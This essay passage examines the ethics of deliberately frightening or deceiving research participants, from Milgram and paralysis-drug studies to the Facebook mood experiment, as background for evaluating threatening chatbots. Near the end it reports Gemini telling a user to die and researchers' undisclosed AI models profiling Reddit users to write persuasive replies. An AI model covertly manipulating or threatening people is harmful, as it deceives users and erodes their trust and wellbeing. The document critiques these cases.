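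A third experiment made soldiers believe they had injured someone. Each man connected some wires and threw a switch, which set off an explosion in the canyon below. A recorded voice told him that a man was badly hurt and asked whether he had done the wiring correctly. The only telephone was broken, and he spent 45 minutes trying to fix it. The 28 men described guilt and fear of punishment as well as fright, so this experiment is a poorer model of acute fear than the artillery one. Levels of a type of white blood cell that becomes scarcer under stress fell in 15 of the 16 men whose blood the researchers compared with a later sample.

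None of the men had agreed to take part. In *Performance Decrement under Psychological Stress*, Berkun (1964) describes them as trainees who did not know they were in an experiment. He had earlier told a meeting of the American Psychological Association that the research required surprise and so could not use volunteers. Under the association's present code, a psychologist could not repeat the experiment.

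Berkun and colleagues had a clinical psychologist explain the deception to each man on the spot. The men discussed it in groups that evening, and interviewers saw them again one or two weeks later. The researchers found no lasting ill effects and said the men felt positively about having taken part.

This is decent evidence that most of the men recovered within two weeks, but weak evidence about rarer or later harm. The interviewers worked for the project, and the men were new recruits who may have hesitated to complain. The researchers had also selected only soldiers in the army's two highest categories of mental and physical fitness. A random sample of chatbot users would include many less resilient people.

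### Patients who could not breathe

The most frightening of these experiments used succinylcholine, a drug that paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, but leaves the patient conscious. Researchers at Queen's University in Canada gave it to men with alcoholism, hoping the men would stop drinking if they associated alcohol with terror.

In *Some Effects of Succinylcholine Chloride in Conscious Human Subjects* (1963), Vandewater, Laverty and colleagues describe giving the drug to men who each lay on a couch with a drip in his vein. The researchers injected 20 milligrams without telling the man when, and within about a minute he could neither move nor breathe. Instruments recorded his heart rate, breathing, skin resistance and muscle tension. In two cases the researchers used a hand respirator to help restart breathing.

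The researchers had first tried the drug on themselves. They told patients that it was a possible treatment for alcoholism and that the experience would be highly stressful, but their paper does not mention warning them that they would stop breathing. Afterwards, the patients all stressed how frightening it was to be unable to breathe, and they described a fear of dying.

Some men's heart rates dropped abruptly while they still could not breathe, in one case from about 165 beats a minute to 90 within two seconds. The drug probably caused these drops, but someone watching only the heart monitor might have thought the men were calming down.

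In *Characteristics of a Conditioned Response in Human Subjects During Extinction Trials*, Campbell, Sanderson and Laverty (1964) then studied how long such a fear lasts. They paralysed each patient once with the drug and played a tone as it took effect. All the patients in the main series said they had thought they were dying. The researchers later replayed the tone up to 100 times without the drug. Normally a learned fear fades when nothing bad follows the signal, but most patients' skin responses to the tone became stronger.

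*An Evaluation of Aversion and LSD Therapy in the Treatment of Alcoholism* (Costello, 1969), a review of the research, reports that an injection stopped the first 15 patients' breathing for 90 seconds on average. Similarly, some of them showed only a weak aversion to alcohol in the following days, but it later grew. A debriefing an hour after the injection would have missed this increase.

A later trial followed patients for three months. Many became generally tense after the drug, and those who had received it were more likely than the others to avoid alcohol or be upset by pictures and advertisements of it. But 9 of the 27 paralysed patients abstained completely, compared with 3 of the 15 who had not been paralysed, a difference that was not statistically significant. The investigators suspected that some patients drank to relieve the tension, or out of hostility towards the experimenters.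 Costello still thought it would be unwise to abandon this kind of treatment without more research.

Unlike the soldiers, these patients had agreed to something stressful, but they did so in the hope of a cure, and there is no good evidence that they got one.

### What Milgram did

Stanley Milgram's obedience study is much more famous than any of these, but Milgram was not trying to frighten anyone. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) tested how far ordinary people would go in hurting a stranger when an authority told them to. Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from around New Haven for what they thought was a Yale study of memory and learning.

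Each man met a friendly accountant who appeared to be another volunteer but worked for Milgram. A rigged draw made the participant the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner". The participant watched the experimenter strap the learner into a chair and attach an electrode to his wrist. The participant then went to another room, where he received a real 45-volt shock to convince him that the equipment worked.

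The teacher had to give the learner a shock for every wrong answer, raising it by 15 volts each time. The switches ran from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX". The learner received no shocks, but at 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, then fell silent. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prompts, beginning with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." A teacher who still refused could stop.

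Twenty-six of the 40 men went to 450 volts. Five stopped after 300 volts, four after 315, and the other five between 330 and 375. A group of Yale psychology students had predicted, on average, that about 1% would reach 450 volts.

Many participants found the session very distressing, though others stayed calm throughout. Milgram saw men sweat, tremble, stutter, groan and dig their fingernails into their flesh, and he described such reactions as typical. An observer watched a confident businessman become "a twitching, stuttering wreck" within 20 minutes. Fourteen men had fits of nervous laughter. Three of them lost control completely, and Milgram had to stop one session because the man was convulsing so violently.

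Milgram set out to measure the highest shock each man would give. He could have measured this even if the participant felt nothing, so a gentler method might have answered his question, and Jerry Burger's later replication did stop at 150 volts. An evaluator measuring acute fear can't use a method that gentle, because the participant has to feel the fear. Milgram's participants were also mostly torn between obeying the experimenter and sparing the learner, whereas the soldiers in the canyon feared for their own lives. His study is therefore better evidence about how people recover from severe stress and deception than about what acute fear does to them.

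### Baumrind's criticism and Milgram's reply

The following year, the psychologist Diana Baumrind published her objections in *Some thoughts on ethics of research* (1964). She argued that people who enter a laboratory have a right to expect the psychologist to care about their welfare. She thought the worst long-term harm came from procedures that made people lose their dignity, self-esteem and trust in authority. According to The Open University's *The case against Milgram*, she quoted Milgram's descriptions of his participants' turmoil and objected to his detached tone.

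Baumrind also doubted that a friendly chat at the end could undo such a disturbance. She did not want experiments like Milgram's to continue unless participants knew the dangers beforehand and researchers had shown that their remedies worked. Milgram could have shown that his remedies worked, but he could not have warned participants of the dangers, because men who knew the study was about obedience and the distress it could cause would have behaved differently.

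Milgram replied that he had not intended to cause stress, and that his results were what disturbed people. Macmillan's *The Aftereffects of Milgram's Study* quotes him asking whether anyone would have objected "if everyone had broken off at 'slight shock'". He also argued that each participant was free to disobey, and that treating people as capable of choosing respected their dignity.

Surprise excuses only Milgram's early sessions. The students' predictions suggest that a reasonable researcher could have started the first session without expecting what happened. But Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment with about 800 people, and more than 700 of them took part after he had seen what it did to the first 40. He continued because he judged at the time that the stress was temporary and that participants approved. The freedom to disobey is also a weak defence when the experimenter tells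 people that they have no other choice.

Milgram's case rested mostly on a follow-up questionnaire, which he mailed to participants with a report explaining the deception. About 84% said they were glad or very glad to have taken part, and Discover's *Seven Things You Didn't Know About Stanley Milgram* reports that 1.3% were sorry or very sorry.

Medical Xpress (2014) reports that 659 of the 800 volunteers gave feedback, so about nine people expressed regret. Those who hated the experience may have been less likely to reply, but even if all 141 non-respondents regretted it, the total would be about 19%. The survey is therefore good evidence that only a minority of participants had regrets.

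Participants can be glad they took part in an experiment and still have suffered. The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study* reports that 64% said the experiment had not bothered them at all once it was over. Roughly a third had presumably been bothered at least a little, far more than the 1.3% who were sorry they had taken part.

A psychiatrist also interviewed 40 of the participants who had seemed most distressed. None appeared to have lasting emotional effects, according to a psychology textbook from Macmillan. This result is more reassuring than it would be if the 40 had been chosen at random. But if 7% of such highly distressed people had suffered lasting harm, a sample of 40 would still contain no cases about 1 time in 18. The selection would also miss anyone who stayed calm in the laboratory and began to worry at home.

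### What researchers later found in the archives

Milgram's 1963 paper describes a friendly reconciliation with the learner and an effort to reduce any remaining tension. Many readers took this to mean that participants learned the truth before they went home, and Discover's account repeats that claim.

Two later studies of Milgram's papers and recordings, Ian Nicholson's "Torture at Yale" (2011) and Gina Perry's *Behind the Shock Machine* (2013), found that the debriefing was less thorough, and participants' distress greater, than Milgram had suggested. By Perry's account, about three-quarters of participants left without learning that the shocks were fake. They saw that the learner was alive and friendly, and the staff told them that the shocks had been milder than they seemed. Milgram wanted to keep the secret from spreading around New Haven while the experiments continued. Many participants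 learned the truth only from the report he mailed in the summer of 1962, almost a year after the earliest of them had taken part.

The mailing supports Perry. Milgram felt he had to send everyone a report explaining the deception, which would have been less necessary if they had all heard about it in the laboratory.

It is hard to say how much the delay hurt people. In an interview published by LAist, Perry described a man who had refused to go on with the shocks and was still resentful 50 years later that nobody had told him the truth at the time. She became interested in Milgram after hearing that several participants in a 1973 and 1974 replication at La Trobe University in Melbourne were still suffering decades later. These cases show that lasting distress is possible but not how common it was, because people with bad memories have more reason to talk to a journalist.

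Other recordings suggest that some participants were less deceived than Milgram thought. The British Psychological Society describes a study of 91 interviews held straight after the sessions, in which most participants said they doubted that anyone had been seriously harmed. Some may have said so to excuse themselves. Milgram's participants had rated the last shocks as extremely painful, at an average of 13.4 on a 14-point scale. But if the doubts were sincere, the survey is weaker evidence of what happens to people who are fully deceived.

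The archives undermine Milgram's claim that he looked after his participants properly, though they do not refute his main claim, that most were glad they took part. A man who spends months believing that he gave a stranger severe shocks has still been harmed, even if a later letter corrects that belief and he ticks "glad" on the form that comes with it.

### Does later approval justify the experiment?

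*Subject Reaction* (Milgram, 1977) argues that the main moral justification for such an experiment is that the people who took part judge it acceptable. This view has some merit, because participants know what the experience was like, and critics who have only read about it may exaggerate the harm. If nearly everyone in a study had hated it, that would surely count against it.

But participants' later approval is better evidence that they weren't harmed than that the experimenters had the right to frighten them. If someone drugs a man and carries him onto a roller coaster, the man may enjoy the ride, but it was still wrong to put him there. Berkun's soldiers said they were pleased to have taken part, yet they never had the chance to refuse. The majority's approval also can't excuse what happened to the people who regretted taking part, since nobody had asked them to accept that risk for the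 others.

Researchers can also create the approval they measure. The psychologist Alex Haslam, who studied the questionnaires, told Medical Xpress that participants were not distressed, mainly because they did not think they had done anything wrong, and that they believed this largely because Milgram had persuaded them. Milgram's report to participants had explained why the deception was necessary, and they might have answered differently if Baumrind had written it.

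Relief has a similar effect. When interviewers told Berkun's soldiers that nobody was hurt, most of the men became talkative and exhilarated. Someone who has just learned that he is not going to die, or go to prison, is likely to feel generous towards the person who tells him so. A worse fright may bring greater relief, so a harsher experiment could even get better reviews on the day. An evaluator who wants to use approval as evidence should ask again some months later, using interviewers who had no part in the study.

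Participants' approval also comes too late to help a researcher decide whether to frighten the first participant. Earlier participants' reactions could help later volunteers decide whether to take part, but Milgram and Berkun could not share them without revealing the deception.

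## Can adults consent to being frightened for research?

Adults can consent to strong fear, and ethics committees regularly approve experiments that cause it. The volunteers usually know roughly what is coming and can stop the experiment, and the few follow-up studies have found little lasting harm. Consent offers much weaker protection when the fear depends on a hoax, because people who believe the hoax don't know they are in an experiment they can leave.

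### How researchers frighten volunteers today

Much of what psychologists know about human fear comes from threatening people with electric shocks. *Transdiagnostic physiological correlates of unpredictable threat anticipation* describes a current version of this method at the University of Hamburg. A screen showed participants whether a shock would come at the end of a countdown, without warning, or not at all.

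Carbon dioxide can produce something closer to terror. The brain treats a rise in the gas as a sign of suffocation, so a breath or two of a strong mixture can make a healthy person panic. Griez, Colasanti and colleagues (2007), in *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity*, gave 64 healthy people four mixtures containing between 0 and 35% carbon dioxide, without telling them which was which. Stronger mixtures made people feel worse, in ways that matched the psychiatric definition of panic. In *The relationship between dlPFC activity during unpredictable threat and CO2-induced panic symptoms*, 63 people who breathed a weaker mixture, of 7.5%, also reported much more anxiety than before (an effect size of 1.22).

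In the Trier Social Stress Test, volunteers give a speech and do mental arithmetic aloud in front of an unresponsive panel. This reliably stresses people, but they dread being judged rather than physically harmed, so the test is a poor model of fear for one's life. In trauma-film studies, volunteers watch clips of violence or accidents and often keep a diary of unwanted memories over the following days. The danger in the film is to someone else, so these studies are more relevant to a chatbot that tells horrifying stories than to one that makes threats.

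Researchers can also frighten people with virtual reality. In *Distortions to Passage of Time Judgements (POTJ) due to virtual threat*, 44 fully informed students in Liverpool took a virtual walk on ice that exposed them to a fall. They only had to be over 18 and able to walk unaided.

### One NIH experiment, step by step

Sarigiannidis and colleagues ran one of their experiments at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which screened volunteers far more thoroughly. The researchers advertised in newspapers and on public transport around Washington, D.C. They interviewed applicants by telephone, then brought them in for a physical examination, a urine drug test and a structured psychiatric interview with a clinician. They excluded anyone who had a relevant medical disorder, used psychoactive medication or recreational drugs, or had ever had a psychiatric disorder.

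The 20 volunteers gave written consent and received $140 each. In three rounds, a researcher gave each volunteer gradually stronger shocks through electrodes on the wrist to find the level that person rated 8 out of 10.

The time-judging task then took about ten minutes, and a coloured border on the screen showed volunteers whether they were safe or could get a shock. They never got one, but on a scale from 0 to 1 they rated their anxiety at 0.36 under threat and 0.11 when safe. In the two London experiments that delivered shocks, the ratings were about 0.75 and 0.25, so the difference was roughly twice as large, although those experiments used different volunteers in a different country.

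The NIH volunteers knew almost everything that mattered to their decision. They had felt the shock and helped to set its strength, which gave them better information than a consent form can. They presumably didn't know that the threatened shocks would never come. *Extended amygdala connectivity changes during sustained shock anticipation* describes a similar deception, in which researchers told volunteers to expect between one and five shocks in each threatening block but gave them only one.

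Both deceptions made the experiment milder than the one people had agreed to, and few would resent that. A surprise kidnapping hoax would put people through something harsher than they had agreed to.

According to *A neural oscillatory signature of sustained anxiety*, an Australian threat-of-shock study had the same psychiatric and drug exclusions as two NIH studies but screened less strictly, relying on volunteers' own word. Ethics committee approval therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked a volunteer's history.

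### How often the distress lasts

Most people recover from the milder procedures within the hour. In *Causal Interactive Links Between Presence and Fear in Virtual Reality Height Exposure*, participants' skin conductance returned to about its starting level once they left the virtual height. *Happiness and Inflammatory Responses to Acute Stress* reports that laboratory tasks raised average stress ratings from 1.5 to 4.5 in 133 people with type 2 diabetes, and that the average was back to 1.5 after 45 minutes. An average can return to its starting level even if a few people stay upset.

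Longer follow-up is rare. *Prospective Evaluation of Panic Potentiation Following 35% CO2 Challenge in Nonclinical Subjects* (Harrington, Schmidt and Telch, 1996) describes re-interviews with 62 of 79 young adults a year after they took a single breath of 35% carbon dioxide. None had had an unexpected panic attack before the experiment, and 13 of the 62 had panicked during it. Over the year, nobody developed panic disorder, but six people had at least one unexpected attack: 2 of the 13 who had panicked in the laboratory and 4 of the 49 who had not.

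Harrington and colleagues concluded that the procedure appears safe, but 62 people are too few to rule out uncommon harm. If the procedure caused panic disorder in 4.7% of people, a sample of 62 would still contain no cases about 1 time in 20. The figures for later attacks are even less certain, and are compatible with laboratory panic cutting the odds of a later attack by two-thirds or multiplying them by 12.

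A larger study, *Reactivity to challenge with carbon dioxide as a prospective predictor of panic* (Schmidt, Maner and Zvolensky, 2007), followed 404 people for two years and found a link that the smaller one could easily have missed. People's reactions to the gas strongly predicted later panic attacks, though not panic disorder. The gas may not have caused the attacks, because people prone to panic would probably react badly in the laboratory and have attacks later anyway. Separating the two explanations would require a similar group who never inhaled the gas.

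Higher doses of carbon dioxide are less safe. In *Carbon dioxide tolerability and toxicity in rat and man*, every volunteer assigned to a 7.5% mixture tolerated it for up to an hour, but only 3 of 10 lasted ten minutes on 10%. Neither of the two people given 12% finished, and both became unable to communicate although they looked awake. After consulting the ethics committee, the researchers ended the study early.

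Published results can also leave out the people who were most distressed. *Computational modeling of threat learning reveals links with anxiety and neuroanatomy* excludes 30 participants who abandoned the task, of whom 22 had anxiety disorders and 8 were healthy. The final sample had similar numbers of anxious and healthy people, so the anxious ones were probably much more likely to quit. An evaluation of a frightening AI should record quitting as an outcome, because the people who quit may be the ones the AI frightened most.

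### People who had already chosen to be scared

Some researchers avoid causing the fear themselves. For *Contextual and endogenous effects on physiology during a haunted house fear induction*, Tashjian, Fedrigo and colleagues recruited 156 adults who had already paid to enter a commercial haunted house and signed its legal waiver. The researchers recorded their skin conductance with wristbands and asked them how afraid they expected to be and, afterwards, how afraid they had been.

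The visit lasted about half an hour and covered 17 rooms. In one, a truck raced at kneeling visitors and stopped about 18 inches from the guard rail. In another, vacuums sucked a latex sheet so tightly over people that they couldn't breathe. Visitors rated their fear at 7.2 out of 10 on average. Tashjian and colleagues say some of the rooms were more frightening than US ethics rules allow in a campus laboratory. An institutional review board could approve the study because it added little more than a wristband and some questions to an experience that visitors had already paid for.

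PsyPost's *The benefits of frightening activities depend on what you do afterward* describes a survey of 986 people as they left a haunted attraction in Florida. That is a fairly large sample, but people who hate horror rarely buy tickets, and people with anxiety disorders or heart disease have good reason to stay away. A survey at the exit may also miss visitors who left halfway through.

The setting also differs, since chatbot users are usually alone, while visitors in the study by Tashjian and colleagues came with three or four friends on average. Those with more friends in their group had higher skin conductance, perhaps because they were excited. *Playing With Fear*, a study of 110 visitors to another haunted attraction, found that enjoyment was highest at moderate levels of fear. Somebody who buys a ticket therefore hasn't necessarily agreed to as much fear as the attraction can produce.

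Researchers evaluating an AI can't fully borrow this method. If they put a menacing chatbot in the haunted house, they become responsible for some of the fear and would need the visitors' consent to that as well.

### The case for letting people agree

In testimony to a US presidential bioethics commission in 1998, the psychiatrist Donald Rosenstein defended studies that deliberately cause distress by bringing on symptoms such as panic or low mood, in order to learn what causes those symptoms. He and the bioethicist Franklin Miller had already examined these studies in *Psychiatric symptom-provoking studies* (Miller and Rosenstein, 1997). In his testimony, titled *Psychiatric Symptom Provoking Studies*, Rosenstein recalled that Miller had been troubled by the idea of a person in a white coat making sick people feel worse.

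They argue that a competent adult may choose to suffer briefly for knowledge that could help others, but they set several conditions. Volunteers must understand that the study is not meant to help them and that it will cause symptoms deliberately. Researchers should use the weakest provocation that meets their needs, monitor people afterwards, and normally exclude anyone with a strong history of suicide or violence from high-risk studies.

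Above all, the science must be sound. Rosenstein saw little inherent value in showing that "you can make someone anxious". By that standard, researchers shouldn't frighten anyone just to show that a chatbot can be frightening. The result would have to inform a decision, such as whether a company has good enough safeguards to release a voice-cloning tool.

Rosenstein also argued that the risk is usually modest, partly because most subjects have had the symptoms before, and a 750th panic attack is less distressing than a first. This may be true of patients, but it doesn't apply to healthy volunteers who have never had a panic attack.

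The commissioners were not fully persuaded. Eric Cassell, a physician, replied that ethical guidelines exist for when things go badly. Alexander Capron, a law professor, pointed out that a lack of reported harm means little unless researchers have looked for harm. Rosenstein conceded that long-term follow-up was probably not routine. He could recall one study that checked healthy volunteers a year after they inhaled carbon dioxide, and he said it found no later panic attacks. If he meant the study by Harrington and colleagues, he was too reassuring, because six people had attacks.

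Alta Charo, another law professor, objected that most research only risks harm, whereas these studies cause it deliberately. But some medical trials also deliberately infect healthy volunteers. *Navigating ethics review of human infection trials with Zika* (Miller and Lyerly, 2018) says that researchers have safely and ethically exposed volunteers to infections such as influenza and cholera over the past 40 years, often to test vaccines. If researchers may give consenting adults cholera, frightening them can't be wrong merely because it is intended.

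The analogy with cholera infection studies is weaker for a convincing hoax. Doctors can measure the dose of bacteria and treat the disease, and the bacteria infect even fully informed volunteers, whereas a kidnapping hoax works only on people who don't recognise it as a hoax.

Infection trials also show that a volunteer's consent may not be enough. In 2017 a panel convened by NIH advised against infecting volunteers with Zika for the time being, largely because they might pass the virus to sexual partners or to a fetus. Fear can endanger other people too. A parent who believes their child is in danger might drive recklessly to reach the child.

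### Should there be an upper limit?

Nearly everyone accepts some limit on what adults can consent to in research. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 forbids experiments that researchers have reason to expect will kill or disable people, except perhaps when the doctors are also subjects. People disagree about whether fear that neither kills nor disables can still be too severe for consent to justify.

Capron asked Rosenstein whether he would set any limits on research into important questions about disease. Rosenstein called the question vague. He later said that whether a study was acceptable depended on who the subjects were and how well the researchers protected them, as well as on severity.

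The argument that adults can consent to being frightened for research has some merit. Adults may box, climb mountains and donate a kidney to a stranger, so it would be odd to forbid them ten frightening minutes in a laboratory. Any fixed limit on a fear scale would also be arbitrary, because people use the scales differently.

People can't easily judge in advance a degree of fear they have never felt. The right to stop protects them if they judge wrongly, but severe distress can keep them from using it. Two volunteers who breathed 12% carbon dioxide were unable to communicate for a time, so they could not have asked to stop. A mother who thinks a kidnapper has her daughter will not ask to withdraw from the study either.

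A sensible rule is to prohibit studies in which volunteers might not know they are in an experiment or might be unable to end it. A committee could apply this rule without setting a numerical limit. The rule would permit strong shocks but not a kidnapping hoax that the volunteer fully believes.

Even below that ceiling, screening misses some vulnerable people. *Anxiety responses to CO2 inhalation in subjects at high-risk for panic disorder* (2006) cites three studies in which healthy people with a close relative who had panic disorder became more anxious after inhaling carbon dioxide than people without such a relative. A psychiatric interview that covered only the volunteer's own history would not detect this risk. *The role of the peripheral and central adrenergic system* reports asking volunteers about their relatives and excluding those at risk. It would make sense for researchers testing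 a threatening chatbot to ask volunteers beforehand about stalking and violent former partners, which a standard psychiatric interview may not bring up.

Excluding people at higher risk makes the experiment safer but its results less general. If a chatbot barely frightens people who have never had a psychiatric disorder, that is only weak evidence that it is harmless to people who have had one.

Payment can undermine screening. Someone who needs the money may hide a history of panic attacks, and a laboratory that relies on self-report probably won't find out. NIH's $140 was more tempting than the £4 to £10 that Sarigiannidis and colleagues paid in London, but NIH also checked what applicants told it. Payment can also discourage people from quitting if they would lose money. Paying people in full even if they quit removes that pressure, though a few will leave early for no good reason.

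### Can researchers warn people and still frighten them?

A full warning doesn't always weaken fear. In threat-of-shock studies, the warning produces the anxiety, since volunteers have nothing to dread until someone tells them a shock may come. In *Intermittent theta-burst stimulation to the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex*, researchers explained the rules for the shocks beforehand and displayed the current rule on screen throughout.

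Carbon dioxide also affects people who know they are inhaling it. In *Assessment of the autonomic response to a high dose CO2 inhalation challenge*, researchers told volunteers what sensations to expect and that they could stop at any time. Expectations seem to change the result fairly little. *Placebo Effects Are Small on Average in the 7.5% CO2 Inhalational Model* compares people led to expect lorazepam, a drug that reduces anxiety, with people led to expect salt water.

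Shocks and gas are real, so they stay frightening after a full warning, but a chatbot's empty threat loses most of its effect. Hiding only the timing of a fright may preserve some of that effect. Tashjian and colleagues found that unexpected attacks in the haunted house raised skin conductance more than expected ones, even though every visitor knew that attacks would come. But the two kinds of attack took place in different rooms and involved different scares, so surprise may not explain the whole difference.

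Some bioethicists, including Miller, propose authorised deception for frights that need a false belief. Researchers state on the consent form that they will mislead participants about part of the study, without revealing which part, and promise to explain afterwards. Volunteers who dislike being fooled can refuse. This treats people much better than tricking them without warning, and it works well for mild deceptions such as misstating the number of shocks.

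Consent to unspecified deception works less well for studies that cause terror. Someone who gives it probably imagines a misleading questionnaire, not a call from a supposed kidnapper. Researchers would therefore have to state on the consent form how frightening the experience could be, and that it might involve the volunteer's family. The American Psychological Association's rule against deceiving people about severely distressing research has no exception for those who agreed to be deceived, so psychologists would have to argue that such a form left nothing important out.

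A consent form that explicit would also put volunteers on guard, so researchers couldn't easily tell whether a low fear rating meant the AI was unconvincing or the volunteer remembered the form.

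## What did the Facebook and Reddit experiments show about testing people without their consent?

In 2012, Facebook experimented on users who did not know they were taking part, and a team linked to the University of Zurich did the same on Reddit in 2024 and 2025. The settings were more realistic than a laboratory, but the researchers learned little about what people felt and had no reliable way to notice or help anyone they upset. A hidden test of fear would have the same faults and worse consequences.

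### What Facebook did to people's feeds

Facebook's News Feed uses software to choose which of their friends' posts users see. In *Research at Facebook*, Schroepfer (2014), then the company's chief technology officer, recalls that studies in 2011 had suggested that friends' happy posts made people feel bad. He says Facebook thought it important to find out whether this was true.

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes a Facebook experiment that ran from 11 to 18 January 2012 and involved 689,003 people. One group saw fewer posts containing positive words, and another saw fewer containing negative words. Each time a user loaded the feed, the software dropped each post of the relevant kind with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user. The dropped posts stayed visible on friends' own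 pages. Two comparison groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

The researchers then counted emotional words in the users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words per ten thousand (an effect size of 0.02) and about four more negative ones (0.001). People who saw fewer negative posts used about seven fewer negative words per ten thousand and six more positive ones.

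These tiny average effects do not show that nobody was hurt. An effect size of 0.02 could mean that everyone shifted very slightly, or that 1% of people shifted by two standard deviations, which is a lot, and the rest didn't shift at all. Each group had about 155,000 people, so 1% would be about 1,550 people. Kramer and colleagues published only averages, which can't distinguish the two cases.

### Did the study measure emotion?

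The software counted a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word, so "I'm not happy" would count. *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment* quotes the psychologist John Grohol, who thought the researchers relied too much on their tools without discussing the limitations. His complaint is fair, but the software applied the same rule to every group, so its mistakes would more likely hide a difference between groups than create one.

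A deeper problem is that people can change what they write without changing how they feel. *In defense of Facebook* (Yarkoni, 2014) points out that someone may hold back good news because it seems inappropriate to celebrate while friends are grieving. The effects were so small that very few such decisions would be enough to produce them. Kramer and colleagues argued that users weren't just copying their friends, because seeing fewer negative posts also led people to write more positive words. But tact would have the same result, since people who see less grief feel freer to share good news.

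Word counts would be even worse for measuring fear. Negative words can express anger or sadness, and a frightened person may write nothing. Facebook's analysis covered only people who posted at least once during the week, so it left out anyone too upset to post. An evaluator who copied this method could miss the most frightened people and conclude that the AI was fairly harmless.

### How the study avoided ethics review

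Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Guillory was his graduate student at the time of the experiment. Cornell's IRB decided it did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment independently and Hancock had seen only the results. In The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), the law professor James Grimmelmann notes other accounts that are hard to reconcile with this. The published paper credits all three authors with designing the research. Susan Fiske, who edited it for the journal PNAS, said the authors had told her that their university's IRB had approved the study.

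Cornell may well have been right about the rules, which do not bind a private company. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer who became the study's best-known defender, agreed that federal policy did not require a review, according to VentureBeat's *Cornell University we didn't review Facebook's mood manipulation experiment*. As a result, no independent committee weighed the risks to nearly 700,000 people, although the journal believed one had.

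Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they joined. This claim is weak because hardly anyone reads such a policy, and anyone who did could not have learned from it that this experiment would happen. Forbes also reported in 2014 that Facebook had added research to the policy's list of uses for user data only in May 2012, four months after the experiment.

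PNAS did not retract the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014), the journal's editor-in-chief defended the decision to publish but worried that Facebook's practices may have been "not fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent" and letting people opt out.

In October 2014 Schroepfer admitted that Facebook should have considered non-experimental methods and had more senior people review the study. He announced training for staff and an internal panel to review research on sensitive topics such as emotions. He did not promise to ask users for consent or to debrief them. Fortune's *Facebook changing research methods after controversial mood study* (2014) noted that the company gave no details about outside auditors and kept the right to run any experiment it chose.

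Researchers could already study part of the question without an experiment. In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (2014), Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, including Kramer, found that rain changed the emotional content of people's posts and also of posts by their friends in cities where it was dry. The researchers hid no posts, and their results provided evidence that emotional expression spreads between friends, but the study could not show what a change to the feed would do.

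### Does refusing to test protect anyone?

Critics of the Facebook study mainly complained that users had agreed only to the standard terms of service and that no outsider had meaningfully reviewed the ethics, according to *Emotional Contagion*, part of the social research textbook Bit by Bit. The study apparently didn't screen users either, since the only entry requirement that Kramer and colleagues mention is viewing Facebook in English. There was apparently no debriefing. Users heard about the experiment more than two years later, mostly from the news, and apparently never learned whether they had been in it. Smithsonian Magazine's *Not Only Was Facebook's Massive Mood Manipulation Study Not Very Nice* reports Kramer's response that "our goal was never to upset anyone", which an evaluator trying to measure fear could not claim.

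Meyer replied that companies constantly change their products without testing how the changes affect people. In *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*, she and a co-author observe that Facebook began as a new way to share emotional information, with unknown effects on users' moods. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, Meyer (2015) describes an "A/B illusion" that makes people more suspicious of a company that gives different users two versions of a product than of one that gives everyone a single untested version. Everyone who gets the untested version is also exposed to its effects, and nobody finds out what those effects were.

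Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, looked for this illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one, people read about a hospital director who wanted to remind doctors of safety precautions, and rated the director's decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The average rating was 3.93 for printing the precautions on badges and 4.35 for hanging them on posters, but 2.74 for running an experiment to compare the two. In the four studies where the researchers sorted people's comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained about a lack of consent or notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy did so, although there was nothing about consent in either kind of story.

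Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, reply that an experiment gives people more to dislike because it includes two policies. If 30% of diners can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to a restaurant that serves one or the other at random, even if none of them minds experiments. The researchers reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios, comparing ratings of each experiment with an estimate of how people would rate whichever policy they liked less. The averages were almost equal, at 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the less-liked policies. The hospital story was not among the seven. They suspect that people disliked the hospital experiment because only in the experiment does the director know of two life-saving measures and withhold one.

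Their explanation seems better for most of the scenarios, but Meyer's argument doesn't depend on the surveys, because an untested product can hurt people whatever they think of experiments. Vidhay Reddy was using Google's Gemini for coursework, not taking part in an experiment, when it produced a message telling him to die.

In *Critical condition*, the same three researchers found that people judge an experiment mainly by the least acceptable thing it does to anyone. This rule is useful for fear research. Suppose a company suspects that its companion chatbot sometimes frightens people. It could give half its users a version with a new safeguard and see whether complaints fall. Nobody would be worse off unless the safeguard backfired. Making the chatbot menacing for half the users would be different, because no company could defend doing that to all of them. Meyer's argument therefore supports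 measuring the fear a product already causes, but not testing how much it could cause at its worst.

Public criticism can also make companies more secretive. According to Bit by Bit, some people argue that companies have kept running such experiments but stopped talking about them. If so, the outcry over Facebook protected users less than it seemed to.

### AI-written arguments on Reddit

On Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". *Can AI Change Your View?* describes how the anonymous Zurich team used language models to earn deltas. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team's accounts commented on 1,061 posts without disclosing that AI had written the comments.

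In a third of the experiment, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. Models then drafted 16 replies, a language model picked the best, and an account posted it. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the profiling instructions, in which the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

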